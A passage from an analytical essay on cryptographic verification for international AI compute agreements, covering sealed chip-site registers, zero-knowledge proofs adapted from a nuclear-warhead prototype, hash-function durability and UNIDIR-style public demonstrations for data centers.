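With a sealed list, the question also has to go to the declaring state, because nobody else can open the leaf, and the state then learns which coordinates its rival has noticed. If it has an undeclared cluster there, it can start moving the chips immediately. The right to inspect a location whose leaf is empty must therefore take effect almost immediately. It would be safer still for inspectors to name the coordinates only when they arrive in the area, as with site codes.

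### New sites and moved chips

Philippe and colleagues mainly describe a freeze, in which North Korea would stop producing weapons material and agree not to move assets between sites. But a sealed list of AI chips would soon be out of date, because companies open data centers, replace old hardware and resell it.

The scheme allows the state to publish a new root at regular intervals. The state signs each root together with a hash of the previous period's signed commitment. This links the roots into a chain, so the state can't later replace a root without breaking the link. If the example state published a root every 90 days, the update interval in the MIRI draft, it would have issued about 20 by the end of the fifth year.

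Inspectors can use old roots to check a site's history. When they open record 17 in the third year, they can ask the state to open the same record in every earlier root. If the site has 10,000 chips now but had 30,000 six months ago, the state should have sent a notice of the transfer. Inspectors should also put sites already visited back into the draw, since those sites may have changed. If they drew eight of the 40 sites each year, they would have seen about 27 different sites after five years, leaving about 13 sealed.

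The state has to choose a new random number for every leaf each period. If it reused the old ones, every unchanged part of the tree would keep the same hash. An observer who had received proofs in two successive periods could then compare them and see which branches had changed. Since each branch represents an area on the map, the observer could narrow down the location of a new data center without asking about it.

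Transfers between sites are harder to check. Suppose site 12 sends 5,000 chips to site 30. The next root will cover both new inventories, but inspectors can't confirm that the two changes match until they open both records. If they draw eight of the 40 sites, the chance of drawing both in the same year is (8 × 7)/(40 × 39), or less than 4%. With more elaborate proofs, inspectors can check such an update while the records stay sealed. Without them, an inspectorate would have to receive the transfer notices and supervise the moves, as the MIRI draft requires.

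Because a sealed entry takes almost no effort to make and reveals nothing, the agreement could require one for new construction before digging begins. If analysts later found a half-finished hall, they could use old satellite images to date the start of work, then ask the state to open the leaf in the last root before that date. An empty leaf would prove that the state had broken the rule, and the state could not claim a grace period.

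### How long the seal has to hold

The seal must stop the state from changing a record until inspectors have opened and checked it, which takes at most five years in the example. But it must stop others from reading the record for as long as the address is worth hiding, which could be the life of the building if inspectors never select that site.

Hash functions become less secure over time. In 2005 the National Academies used one called SHA-1 as their example and described it as secure, but by 2017 researchers had produced two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash. A state could use such a pair, called a collision, to cheat. It would prepare an honest and a dishonest version of a record with the same hash, seal it, and later open whichever version suited it. But it would have to prepare both versions before sealing. A method for making collisions discovered afterwards wouldn't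 help the state change an old record. For that, it would need to find a second record that matches an existing hash, which is much harder.

An attacker would have to work backwards from the hash to read a sealed record. Philippe and colleagues knew of no successful attack of this kind on the hash functions that NIST, the US standards agency, recommended in 2019. Reversing a 256-bit hash by trying every possibility would take about 2<sup>256</sup> steps, while finding a collision (two inputs with the same hash) would take about 2<sup>128</sup>. *Computational Records with Aging Hardware* (2021) also describes SHA-256, a widely used hash function, as secure.

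A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum search method, would reduce the search from 2<sup>256</sup> steps to about 2<sup>128</sup>, which is still far out of reach. Quantum methods also speed up the search for collisions in theory, but a 512-bit hash would restore the safety margin. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key or sign documents, is much more vulnerable to quantum computers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing vulnerable signature and key-exchange methods.

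At the start of December 2026, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its method does not break either standard in practice. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies said that the recent advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat" but asked industry to upgrade quickly. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson also sees no immediate danger, but says in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026) that nobody can afford to dismiss the result. Hash commitments do not depend on the problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie both standards.

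The October result on 3-SAT seems more relevant to hashes. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of simple conditions, and reversing a hash can be written as such a problem. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proved that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows more slowly than exponentially with *n*, the number of variables. Many researchers had assumed the opposite. But the result is not an attack on any hash function in use, because the theorem only describes what happens as *n* grows without limit. It does not establish that the method beats ordinary guessing for a problem of a particular size, and a modern hash function written as a 3-SAT problem has many thousands of variables, far more than the 256 bits an attacker would otherwise have to guess.

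There may be other discoveries. gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that AI companies have told the US government about findings that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. According to Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the NSA's warning was prompted by unpublished findings from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are separate from the papers Anthropic has released. The NSA's advice concerns public-key systems, but outsiders can't check which systems the findings affect. There is also no mathematical proof that any function in use is truly one-way, or even that one-way functions exist, as Quanta Magazine explained in 2022. Cryptographers instead trust functions that have survived many attempts to break them.

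Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions so that the seal holds if at least one of them is sound. Governments that distrust each other could also each contribute a function they trust. China, for example, might prefer its own standard, SM3, to SHA-256, which the NSA designed. The simplest combination, writing the two hashes side by side, would stop the state from changing a record if either function was sound, but it could reveal the record if either was weak. Philippe and colleagues point to more careful constructions that both prevent changes and keep the record secret.

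If doubts arise about a hash function, the state can seal its list again with a better one. This renews the commitment but does not protect the old records, because rivals will have kept the earlier roots and proofs. The state should therefore use long secret random numbers from the start. If a secret number has 512 bits and the hash has 256, about 2<sup>256</sup> secret numbers should fit the hash for any guess about the record, as long as the function spreads its results evenly. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power would find matches for both "site" and "no site" and could not tell which was true.

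An encrypted copy of the list offers no such protection, because anyone who later breaks the encryption can read the whole list. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. If the example state emailed inspectors an encrypted address, a rival could store the message and perhaps read it in ten years, when the data center would still be standing. The state could avoid this by handing over each opened record on paper when the inspectors arrive.

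## Proving totals from sealed records: the 2025 nuclear warhead tracking prototype

Inspectors can check a sealed record only after the state opens it, so they cannot be sure that the records add up to the declared total until every record is open. A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that a statement about hidden data is true, could confirm the sum on the first day. The example state could use one to show that its 40 sealed records add up to 3,440,000 H100-equivalents without disclosing any site's address or capacity.

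*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) presents a prototype that makes zero-knowledge proofs about warheads. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies proposed the system and showed a version to the US State Department in 2023. The system is meant for a future treaty that would count the warheads themselves, including shorter-range ones, which have largely gone unverified. The US government estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range warheads.

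### The warhead passport

In the prototype, every warhead has a "passport", a confidential history that gains an entry whenever a crew moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead. The entry records the time, the place, the warhead's status, what the crew did and who was responsible. It also identifies certain components, such as the tritium bottle and the batteries, which need regular replacement.

The owner adds a secret random value to each field, hashes the fields separately and joins the hashes in a Merkle tree. It sends the tree's root to the other country as a commitment to the whole entry, and can later reveal individual fields. The prototype derives all the random values from one master key. This saves storage, but a spy who copied the key could test guesses against every entry the country had sealed.

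Each entry also contains the root of the warhead's previous entry. If the owner altered an old entry, its root would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. These links are sealed too, so the other country can't tell which of the strings it receives concern the same warhead, or even how many warheads there are.

With each commitment, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules. Software first translates the rules into equations, called constraints, that the hidden data must satisfy. For example, the equation x(x − 1) = 0 is true only if x is 0 or 1, so it can restrict a field to yes or no. Perry and Zhukov's rules require each entry to be later than the one before and each location to be on an agreed list. When one crew hands a warhead to another, the entry must name two different people.

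At agreed intervals, each country can also challenge some of the other's commitments and ask to see particular fields. Suppose the United States marks a warhead at its Pantex plant in Texas as inactive, then sends another update when it finishes maintenance. Russia later challenges the second update. The United States reveals the operation, the location and the link to the previous entry, along with the hashes needed to check them against the commitment. Russia then also knows where the warhead was at the first update, because the rules require a transport entry whenever a warhead moves.

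A state may also break a rule for an innocent reason. In another of the paper's examples, Russia sends a warhead by train on a trip that must take 72 to 80 hours, and a blizzard delays it by a day. Russia can't prove that the next entry follows the rules, so it marks the entry as an exception, proves that it has done so, and opens the field containing its explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or refer the case to a joint commission.

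An AI agreement would need a similar procedure for fires, thefts and attacks, but the explanations should go only to the inspectorate so that they don't help an attacker assess the damage.

### What the tests measured

The prototype uses both the American SHA-256 and a Russian standard, GOST R 34.11-94, because neither country would trust the other's hash function alone. It writes the two hashes side by side, the simple combination that Philippe and colleagues wanted to improve on.

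Perry and Zhukov ran their tests on a rented cloud server with 64 gigabytes of memory. The times in the table are averages.

| Measurement | Russian rules | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 23,254,511 | 23,266,813 |
| Test cases | 92 | 59 |
| Time to prepare the data for a proof | 4 min 24 s | 4 min 25 s |
| Time to make the proof | 32 min 49 s | 32 min 50 s |
| Time to check the proof | 23.18 ms | 22.69 ms |
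| Size of the proof | 384 bytes | 384 bytes |

These results come from software running on invented data. The project team based the fields and rules on unclassified documents and on advice from retired Defense Department staff who knew the two countries' inventory systems, but it had no real warhead records.

Checking a proof takes almost no time, and the records need little storage. Perry and Zhukov calculate that a treaty with 10,000 updates a day would produce about 22 gigabytes in 30 years. Making each proof takes 37 minutes, including preparation, so 10,000 a day would keep about 260 such servers busy around the clock. A government could afford that, but it would not want to handle a thousand times as many updates.

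The two hash functions account for much of this computation because they were not designed for such proofs. Proving that one record belongs to a Merkle tree takes about 826,000 constraints with SHA-256, but only 4,050 with Poseidon, a newer hash function designed for this kind of proof. Simpler rules also reduce the computation. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) reports generating proofs about financial transactions in 1.05 to 1.41 seconds with Groth16, the proof system that the warhead prototype uses.

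### One passport per site

A chip register could work the same way, but giving every chip its own passport would take too long. The first entries for the example state's 3.44 million chips would take one server about 240 years, or 1,000 servers about three months. One passport per site would be better. Each entry would contain the site's address, its capacity and a Merkle root covering the serial numbers of all the chips there. The state would add an entry whenever a shipment arrived or left.

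The register would also need a kind of proof that the warhead system does not include. Each of Perry and Zhukov's proofs concerns two consecutive entries for one warhead, and none establishes a total. To back up a declared total, a state has to prove that the latest entries for all its sites add up to that total.

### Adding up sealed capacities

Adding two hashes gives a meaningless number. With Pedersen commitments, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, anyone can multiply the commitments to several numbers and get a commitment to their sum. To commit to a number v, the state picks a secret random number r and calculates:

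C = g<sup>v</sup> × h<sup>r</sup> mod p

Here p is a prime number, g and h are fixed public numbers, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. In a small example, p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, and three sites hold one, two and three units of compute, where each unit is 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| Site | Units (secret) | Random number (secret) | Commitment (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>5</sup> mod 23 = 3 |
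| B | 2 | 2 | 2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> mod 23 = 13 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2<sup>3</sup> × 3<sup>3</sup> mod 23 = 9 |

The state declares a total of six units and reveals that its random numbers add up to 10. A verifier multiplies the three commitments, 3 × 13 × 9 = 351, and divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 6. The verifier then calculates 2<sup>6</sup> × 3<sup>10</sup> = 3,779,136, which also leaves 6 when divided by 23, so the total is right. The verifier still can't tell what site A holds, because its commitment, 3, fits both zero units with the random number 1 and two units with the random number 9.

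With numbers this small, the state could use that ambiguity to claim later that site A held two units. In practice, p would be hundreds of digits long. To open a commitment in a second way, the state would have to find which power of g equals h, which no ordinary computer can do for numbers that large.

A large quantum computer would let the state lie about what it had sealed. It would not let anyone read the old commitments, because each one is equally consistent with every possible capacity. Letting the state lie is less harmful than revealing the commitments, because a site's address has to stay secret for longer than its record has to stay fixed.

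The arithmetic also allows negative capacities. In the example, powers of 2 and 3 repeat after 11 steps, so committing to 10 units has the same effect as committing to minus one. The state could add an imaginary site with 10 units and lower the apparent total from six to five. The state therefore has to prove that each capacity is within a sensible range. It can commit to each binary digit of the capacity separately and prove that the digit is 0 or 1, using the equation x(x − 1) = 0. Twenty binary digits cover every whole number from 0 to 1,048,575, which is enough for the example state's largest sites.

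The example state could use the same method to prove that it is under a cap without publishing its total. If the cap were 4 million, it would commit to the difference between the cap and its total, 560,000, and prove that this number isn't negative. Nobody could then subtract last year's total from this year's to find the size of a new site. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a similar use of additive commitments, which would let an AI developer disclose coarse counts about restricted training data without revealing which examples it used.

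### Transfers, duplicates and borders

Additive commitments also help with transfers. If site 12 sends 5,000 chips to site 30, site 12's capacity falls by 5,000, site 30's rises by the same amount, and the total stays the same. The state can prove these changes and the unchanged total without unsealing either record. Inspectors who opened records at random would rarely see both sides of a transfer. If the state replaces all 40 commitments at the same time, observers can't tell which two sites changed. For chips in transit, the register would need a separate entry and an arrival deadline, like the travel times in the warhead rules.

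The state should also prove that no serial number appears twice. Otherwise it could list the same 10,000 chips at two sites and keep another 10,000 off the register without changing the total. To rule out duplicates, it can make a sorted copy of all the serial numbers and prove that each is larger than the one before.

The state also has to prove that the sorted copy contains the same numbers as the register. Suppose the register contains 7, 3 and 9, and the sorted copy 3, 7 and 9. Once the state has committed to both lists, the verifier picks a random number, say 20. The state subtracts each serial number from 20 and multiplies the results, which gives 13 × 17 × 11 = 2,431 for the register and the same for the copy. If the register contained 7, 3 and 3, and the state offered 3, 4 and 7 as the sorted copy, the products would be 3,757 and 3,536. With a very large random number, different lists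 almost never give the same product. The state would do all this inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier would see neither list.

To prove that every site is within the country, the state would first agree with the other parties on a list of the map squares that the country covers. It would then prove that each hidden address falls in one of them. It could do the same for its regions, and prove that the sites in region 1 add up to 750,000 without revealing their addresses.

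That proof covers only the addresses the state recorded. Chips could provide some independent evidence of their location by responding to timed signals. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such checks might reveal only a chip's general location, which is enough for a regional total.

### Matching serial numbers with the chip makers' lists

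The state could invent unique serial numbers, so someone has to compare the register with the chip makers' sales records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database that would record each chip's serial number at the factory, and then its owners and transfers. A state that worries about attacks may not want its serial numbers in such a database, and a chip maker may not want to show its customer list to a foreign government.

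A technique called private set intersection finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. The maker turns each serial number into another number by a public rule, raises that number to a secret power, and sends the result to the state, which raises it to a secret power of its own. The two sides do the same with the state's list, except that the state applies its power first and the maker second. A chip on both lists ends up with the same result, because the order of the powers makes no difference. The two sides use secret powers rather than just exchanging hashes because serial numbers follow patterns and are easy to guess.

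Suppose the rule turns a serial number into 4, the maker's secret power is 3, the state's is 5, and both sides again keep only remainders after dividing by 23. If the maker goes first, 4 becomes 18 and then 3, and if the state goes first, it becomes 12 and then also 3. With very large numbers, neither side could work back from the intermediate results to the other's serial numbers.

If the example state had left out a small site with openly bought chips, 10,000 of the maker's entries would have no match on the register. The maker could give the inspectorate only those serial numbers, and the state would have to account for the chips. The maker would learn which of its chips were on the register, but not where they were.

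Either side could cheat by submitting a false list. The state might submit its purchase records instead of its register, so it should have to prove that its entries come from the sealed site records. The maker's list is harder to check because it comes from outside the state's records. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that relies on answers from an outside source, but that this problem disappears if the source cryptographically signs each answer. A chip maker could sign a record for each chip it sells, and the state could then prove that every chip on its register has a valid signature.

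A signature doesn't help if the maker and the state are working together. A Chinese or American company could sign records for most of its chips and secretly deliver the rest to its own government. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a design for checking what AI chips are used for, raised this kind of collusion. The author agreed that chip tracking was a very important problem, but treated it as out of scope and expected the solutions to be more political than technical. One political solution would be to station foreign inspectors at chip factories, as START did at missile factories, though they could not account for chips that left before they arrived.

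### Consistent records of a false inventory

A state with a secret forty-first site could still pass all of these proofs, as long as the site's chips were missing from both the register and the makers' lists. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes the same weakness in proofs about training runs. A developer that produces all the commitments itself can fabricate a consistent record of a computation that never happened. The paper proposes that auditors install devices to record the traffic between machines, so that some of the evidence is independent of the developer.

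Perry and Zhukov expect governments to keep accurate warhead records because an error could lead to a lost or stolen weapon, and because foreign intelligence agencies might notice if a fake database did not match what they saw. These reasons are weaker for chips. Losing track of a few thousand chips is expensive but not catastrophic. A state could also leave a secret site out of its declaration without falsifying the records for its declared sites.

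Inspectors therefore still have to visit sites, open the records and count the chips. Belfield would audit a chip register at random, because a data center for frontier training needs so many chips that a sample would probably reveal that they had been diverted. Random audits work less well for the example state's small sites, which each hold only 0.29% of its chips.

Inspectors also need to know that the chip they are examining is the one in the record. Labels can be forged, and a government laboratory might extract a chip's secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a method that identifies a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. Each test uses a new starting number, which changes the expected result, so the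 owner can't replay an old answer.

In tests on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run of about three seconds, and every time when it used the better of two runs. Tee and Happel say they have not tested whether the fingerprints survive transport or changes in temperature, or whether someone could simulate a chip. A register would also have to tell millions of chips apart.

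### What the time of an update reveals

In the warhead system, a country sends a commitment as soon as something happens. Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that an observer could compare these updates with satellite images and become more confident about which ones belong together. For a small AI site, that comparison could reveal what the register is supposed to hide.

Suppose the example state sends two updates a day at random times, and a rival is watching a building in region 1. A truck delivers equipment, and an update arrives within the next half hour. That would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If it happened after each of three deliveries, the odds of a coincidence would be roughly 1 in 14,000, and the rival could be fairly sure, without breaking the cryptography, that the building was an AI site.

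Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, address a related problem, that a cheating operator could send secret messages through the timing of data leaving an AI cluster. They point out that later checks on hashed data can't detect this, and they design a gateway that removes the timing patterns as the data passes through.

A register could remove them more simply by sending updates on a fixed schedule. Every midnight, the state would send one update for each site, whether or not anything had changed, and one for each unused place on the list, so that adding a site would not increase the number. A list with 64 places would require 64 proofs a day, which two of the prototype's servers could manage. The other side would learn of changes up to a day later. For transfers, this delay would matter little if the state also had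 to give advance notice, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Challenges are also riskier for data centers than for warheads, because revealing a site's address even once exposes the site permanently. A rival checking a site's past should be able to request its old capacity figures without also getting its address.

### Who makes the proof keys

Groth16 proofs are very small, but they depend on public parameters that someone has to create from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could make convincing proofs of false statements. Perry and Zhukov include the parameters in a one-time setup that the two countries complete before the treaty begins, but do not specify who creates them.

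The declaring state can't make the keys alone, because it could then prove any total it liked. In *Hermes Seal* (2026), a design for messages between self-driving vehicles, an auditing authority makes the keys from a shared public file. An inspectorate could do the same for chips, but one corrupt employee with a copy of the secret numbers could help a state cheat.

It would be safer for the United States, China and the inspectorate to each contribute a secret number, one after another. Nobody could forge a proof without all three numbers, so a government that had destroyed its own number would know that the other side couldn't cheat. The three parties would have to repeat part of the procedure whenever they changed the rules.

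Another family of proofs, called STARKs, avoids secret parameters and relies on hash functions, which would also make it more resistant to quantum computers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use STARKs and estimate that a combined proof for many training steps would take up about 200 kilobytes, which is more than 500 times the size of a warhead proof but smaller than many photographs. For an agreement between rivals, the larger files seem acceptable because the parties would not have to trust anyone's promise to delete a secret number.

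### Proposals for AI

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a design for proving facts about a chip inventory in this way. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing zero-knowledge systems for AI into those that check a model's outputs, those that check each step of training, and those that certify some property of a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and four include cryptographic proofs of training, but the survey lists no cryptographic proof about the register itself.

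The plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues most resembles the warhead prototype. A developer would commit to its training procedure and data in advance, seal intermediate results during the run, and prove that randomly chosen steps were correct. The proofs could also enforce a declared limit on total computation. The team estimates that a proof of concept suitable for deployment would take about 36 months and lists 13 problems that researchers still have to solve. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* more cautiously proposes checking evidence on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

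It should be much easier to prove facts about an inventory than about a training run. The example state's register would have 40 site records and 3.44 million serial numbers, most of which would stay the same from month to month. A proof of training has to cover arithmetic on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Perry and Zhukov have published their code, so developers could adapt its rules for updates and exceptions for use with chips, but they would have to write the proofs for totals, duplicates and sales records themselves.

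## Showing the site and hiding its contents: UNIDIR's 2025 silo procedure

A sealed register can keep a small site's address secret, but it can't hide a campus that satellites have already photographed. Missile silos are also hard to hide. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) recounts how private analysts found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months in 2021.

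It is much harder to tell what a silo contains. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos in its three new fields. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) saw no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, though they accept that they may have missed it. The uncertainty matters for arms control. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) wants the United States, Russia and China each to pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. By his count, China has about 492, or 642 if every launcher is loaded.

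In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Patton and Podvig propose a way for a state to show that its silos are empty without negotiating with anyone. Under this approach, which they call demonstrative verification, the state makes a public promise, publishes the procedure for proving that it is keeping it, and relies on tools that anyone can use.

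### The sealed list and the public draw

In UNIDIR's main example, a state has 300 silos and promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. It publishes the name and coordinates of every silo. It also makes a secret, numbered list of 200 empty silos and publishes a hash commitment to each entry.

Every six months, the state has to show that one silo from the list is empty. Patton and Podvig work through a demonstration set for 18 June 2025. At 19:30 UTC on 17 June, the state takes a 512-bit random number that the University of Chile has just published. The university generates these numbers from sources including earthquake readings and Santiago's public transport data. The state reads the first 32 bits as a whole number, divides it by 200 and adds 1 to the remainder, which gives 142. The next 32 bits give 138 in the same way.

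The state then reveals entries 138 and 142, which name silos D-96 and E-15. Anyone can check both entries against the published hashes. The last bit of the Chilean number decides between the two silos. Here the number is even, which selects the lower entry, so the state must open silo D-96 the next day.

The procedure needs no treaty partner because it relies on public services. In the North Korean scheme by Philippe and colleagues, inspectors had to supply a random number. Here the state uses the Chilean university's random number to choose the silo, and commercial satellites check that silo. A state that distrusted the university could use the EuroMillions lottery instead. A rival can't block the demonstration by refusing to attend, as it could if the state had to invite inspectors.

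### Looking into the silo

On the chosen day, the state opens the silo's cover and keeps it open while satellites pass. Commercial optical satellites can show details as small as about 30 centimeters, but they need daylight and clear skies. It is hard to tell from existing pictures of open silos whether a missile is inside, so the state can help by lighting the shaft. Radar satellites work at night and through clouds, but their images take more expertise to interpret.

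Patton and Podvig suggest that observers may not need to see inside the silo, because a state would be very unlikely to leave a loaded one open to the weather for long. Missiles and warheads normally have to stay in a controlled environment. The state could also livestream the opening, with a live radio broadcast playing in the background to prove the time. The crew could prove the location by painting a pattern beside the silo on camera and leaving it there until a satellite photographs it.

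Morić and Korda say it is still unknown whether commercial satellites can reliably distinguish a loaded silo from an empty one. A state might cover a missile to make the silo look empty, or put an inflatable in an empty silo to make it look loaded. Military satellites can take more detailed images. An American satellite photograph that President Trump posted in 2019 had a resolution of about 10 centimeters, so a rival government could probably check a demonstration better than the public could.

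Patton and Podvig also outline a field experiment. A team would put the lists on a website, run the draw, film the silo being opened and order satellite images of the opening. Ideally the team would use one of the 50 American silos that held no missile in 2025. Otherwise it could use a training silo, an old test silo at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, or any suitable shaft. There is no public sign that the experiment has taken place. The *Summary of the Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes a related test that UNIDIR ran with the Swiss armed forces, of ways to verify that a storage site contains no nuclear weapons.

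### What a skeptic could dispute

One day's notice might give a crew enough time to empty a silo. Patton and Podvig conclude that it would not, because they estimate that crews need several hours to remove the part of the missile that holds the warheads and several more to remove the missile itself. But Morić and Korda cite an estimate of 12 hours for loading a large Russian missile. If unloading takes about as long, a well-prepared crew could finish within a day, although satellites might see its cranes and heavy vehicles.

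Duplicate entries are a more serious weakness. Suppose the state has loaded 150 silos instead of 100. That leaves 150 empty silos, 50 short of the 200 it has to list. If it fills the gap with 50 loaded silos, each demonstration has a one in four chance of picking one of them, and the chance of this happening within two years is 68%. If it lists 50 of its empty silos twice instead, every silo it has to open will be empty.

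To guard against this, Patton and Podvig have two entries revealed each time, but they acknowledge that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. Here, 50 of the 19,900 possible pairs are duplicates. If the state publishes a fresh list each time, as the procedure allows, the trick will be exposed about once in 400 demonstrations, or once in 200 years. The state could remove the doubt with a zero-knowledge proof that all 200 entries are different, like the proof that no serial number appears twice in a chip register.

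The hashes also have to be longer than in the worked example, which shortens them to eight characters. At a million hashes a second, a state could take a little over an hour to find another entry whose hash has the same eight characters, and then reveal whichever silo suited it.

### Sealing what a data center does

The example state could use a similar procedure for its 16 large and medium sites. It would publish their addresses and seal a record for each site. Separate layers of the record would contain the number and type of chips, whether the site trains the country's most advanced models, and what it is currently doing.

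Suppose the state promises that no more than four of the 16 sites train advanced models and that the other 12 only run finished ones. It seals a list of the 12, and a public draw selects one for demonstration every six months. An attacker learns from each demonstration that he can ignore the selected site, because it only runs finished models.

Disclosing empty silos hardly matters when there are 300 silos. Patton and Podvig count 20 empty silos disclosed in ten years, but each draw selects two silos, so the true figure would be about 36 if no missiles moved. The chance that any remaining silo was loaded would rise only from 33% to 38%. With 16 data centers, four of which train advanced models, the chance that any remaining site is a training site would rise from 25% to 50% after eight demonstrations, if each picked a new site. After 12, the attacker would know all four training sites.

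The state can prevent this by starting its next training run at another site. It would then seal a new list, and what attackers had learned from earlier demonstrations would be out of date. A site's function can therefore become secret again, unlike its address. To move training in this way, the state would have to equip more sites than it needed with the fast links between chips that training requires.

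### Checking a site that the draw has selected

The same flexibility makes a demonstration harder to believe. An operator who hears that their site is next can switch from training to serving customers within minutes, and satellite images won't show the difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that these images can't show the chips inside a hall, but describes them as useful for following construction and broadly estimating capacity. Opening the roof, as START required for missile garages, would reveal rows of servers but not what they were computing.

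Verifiers therefore need evidence from inside the building, including evidence of past activity. Inspectors could count the chips, because nobody could remove 100,000 of them in a day. They could also examine the links between the chips to judge whether the site could have trained a large model, but they couldn't tell whether it had trained one.

A tamper-proof power meter would record how much electricity the site had used since the last draw, which would put an upper bound on how many chips could have been running. The readings would be weaker evidence of what the chips were doing. Power use tends to rise and fall during the day when chips serve customers and to be steadier during a training run, but an operator could imitate either pattern.

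Recorded data traffic would be better evidence of a site's function. Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world and hashing everything that passes through. Inspectors could later pick some of the hashes. The operator would have to send the data behind them to a secure facility, which would check that it came from declared work. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

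The taps are meant to stop anyone from secretly sending out the results of an undeclared run. They don't directly prevent the run itself, and someone could still carry a model out of the building on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues therefore also assume physical monitoring of the site.

A state could open a silo on its own, but all these checks require outsiders, or equipment that outsiders trust, inside the building. The public draw would still be useful in an agreement with inspectors, because neither side could accuse the other of choosing sites for political reasons. If the state revealed the selected entry only to the inspectors, everyone else could see that the draw was fair without learning which site it had picked.

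### What an attacker could still work out

Sealing a site's capacity doesn't hide its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates a data center's power from the type, number and size of its cooling units. About 80% of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The chips at one of the example state's large sites draw 350 megawatts, so an estimate would usually fall between 250 and 490 megawatts, compared with 50 to 98 for a medium site, which draws 70. An attacker could easily tell the large sites from the medium ones but couldn't reliably rank two sites of 70 and 90 megawatts.

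In the United States, applications for air-quality permits reveal more, since they list the backup generators and may include blueprints. A state that wanted to keep capacity secret would have to restrict these documents too, and nearby residents might object. Some buildings are harder to assess from above. Amazon's standard data centers, for example, have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

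Keeping the chip type secret makes power a poorer guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts for computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt. An attacker who didn't know whether a site had old or new chips could misjudge its value by a similar factor. But the attacker might guess the chip type from the site's opening date and its owner's purchases, as Epoch AI often does.

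Function seems to be the easiest of these facts to hide. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, and adds that AI companies often keep secret which data centers they rent. Current activity is harder to hide. Satellite Vu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises heat images that show when a new data center starts operating. Such images might show that a site is busy but not what it is being used for.

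### Strike more sites or give up

Suppose one of the 16 sites is training the country's most advanced model, and an attacker can hit four. If all 16 seem equally likely, the attacker has a 25% chance of hitting the right one. If he correctly assumes that such a model needs a large site, he will hit the four large ones and be certain of including the right one.

The state could train the model at a medium site instead, but a run that takes two months on 500,000 chips would take about ten months on 100,000. If it had spread the 3.2 million chips evenly over the 16 sites, the run would take about five months at any of them. Concealing the sites' functions therefore slows a country's AI development unless it can train one model efficiently across several sites.

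With 16 equally likely sites, an attacker who wanted at least a 90% chance of success would have to destroy 15. A government could hardly present that as a warning, as it might the bombing of one data center. If it wanted to stop only a single project and feared retaliation, it would probably hesitate. But if it attacked anyway, the secrecy would have made the strike much larger.

Hiding what each site does would do less to discourage an attacker who wanted to cause general economic damage, because he wouldn't need to know which site trained models. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex suggest that some attackers are willing to hit a large share of the available targets.

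### Decoys and empty halls

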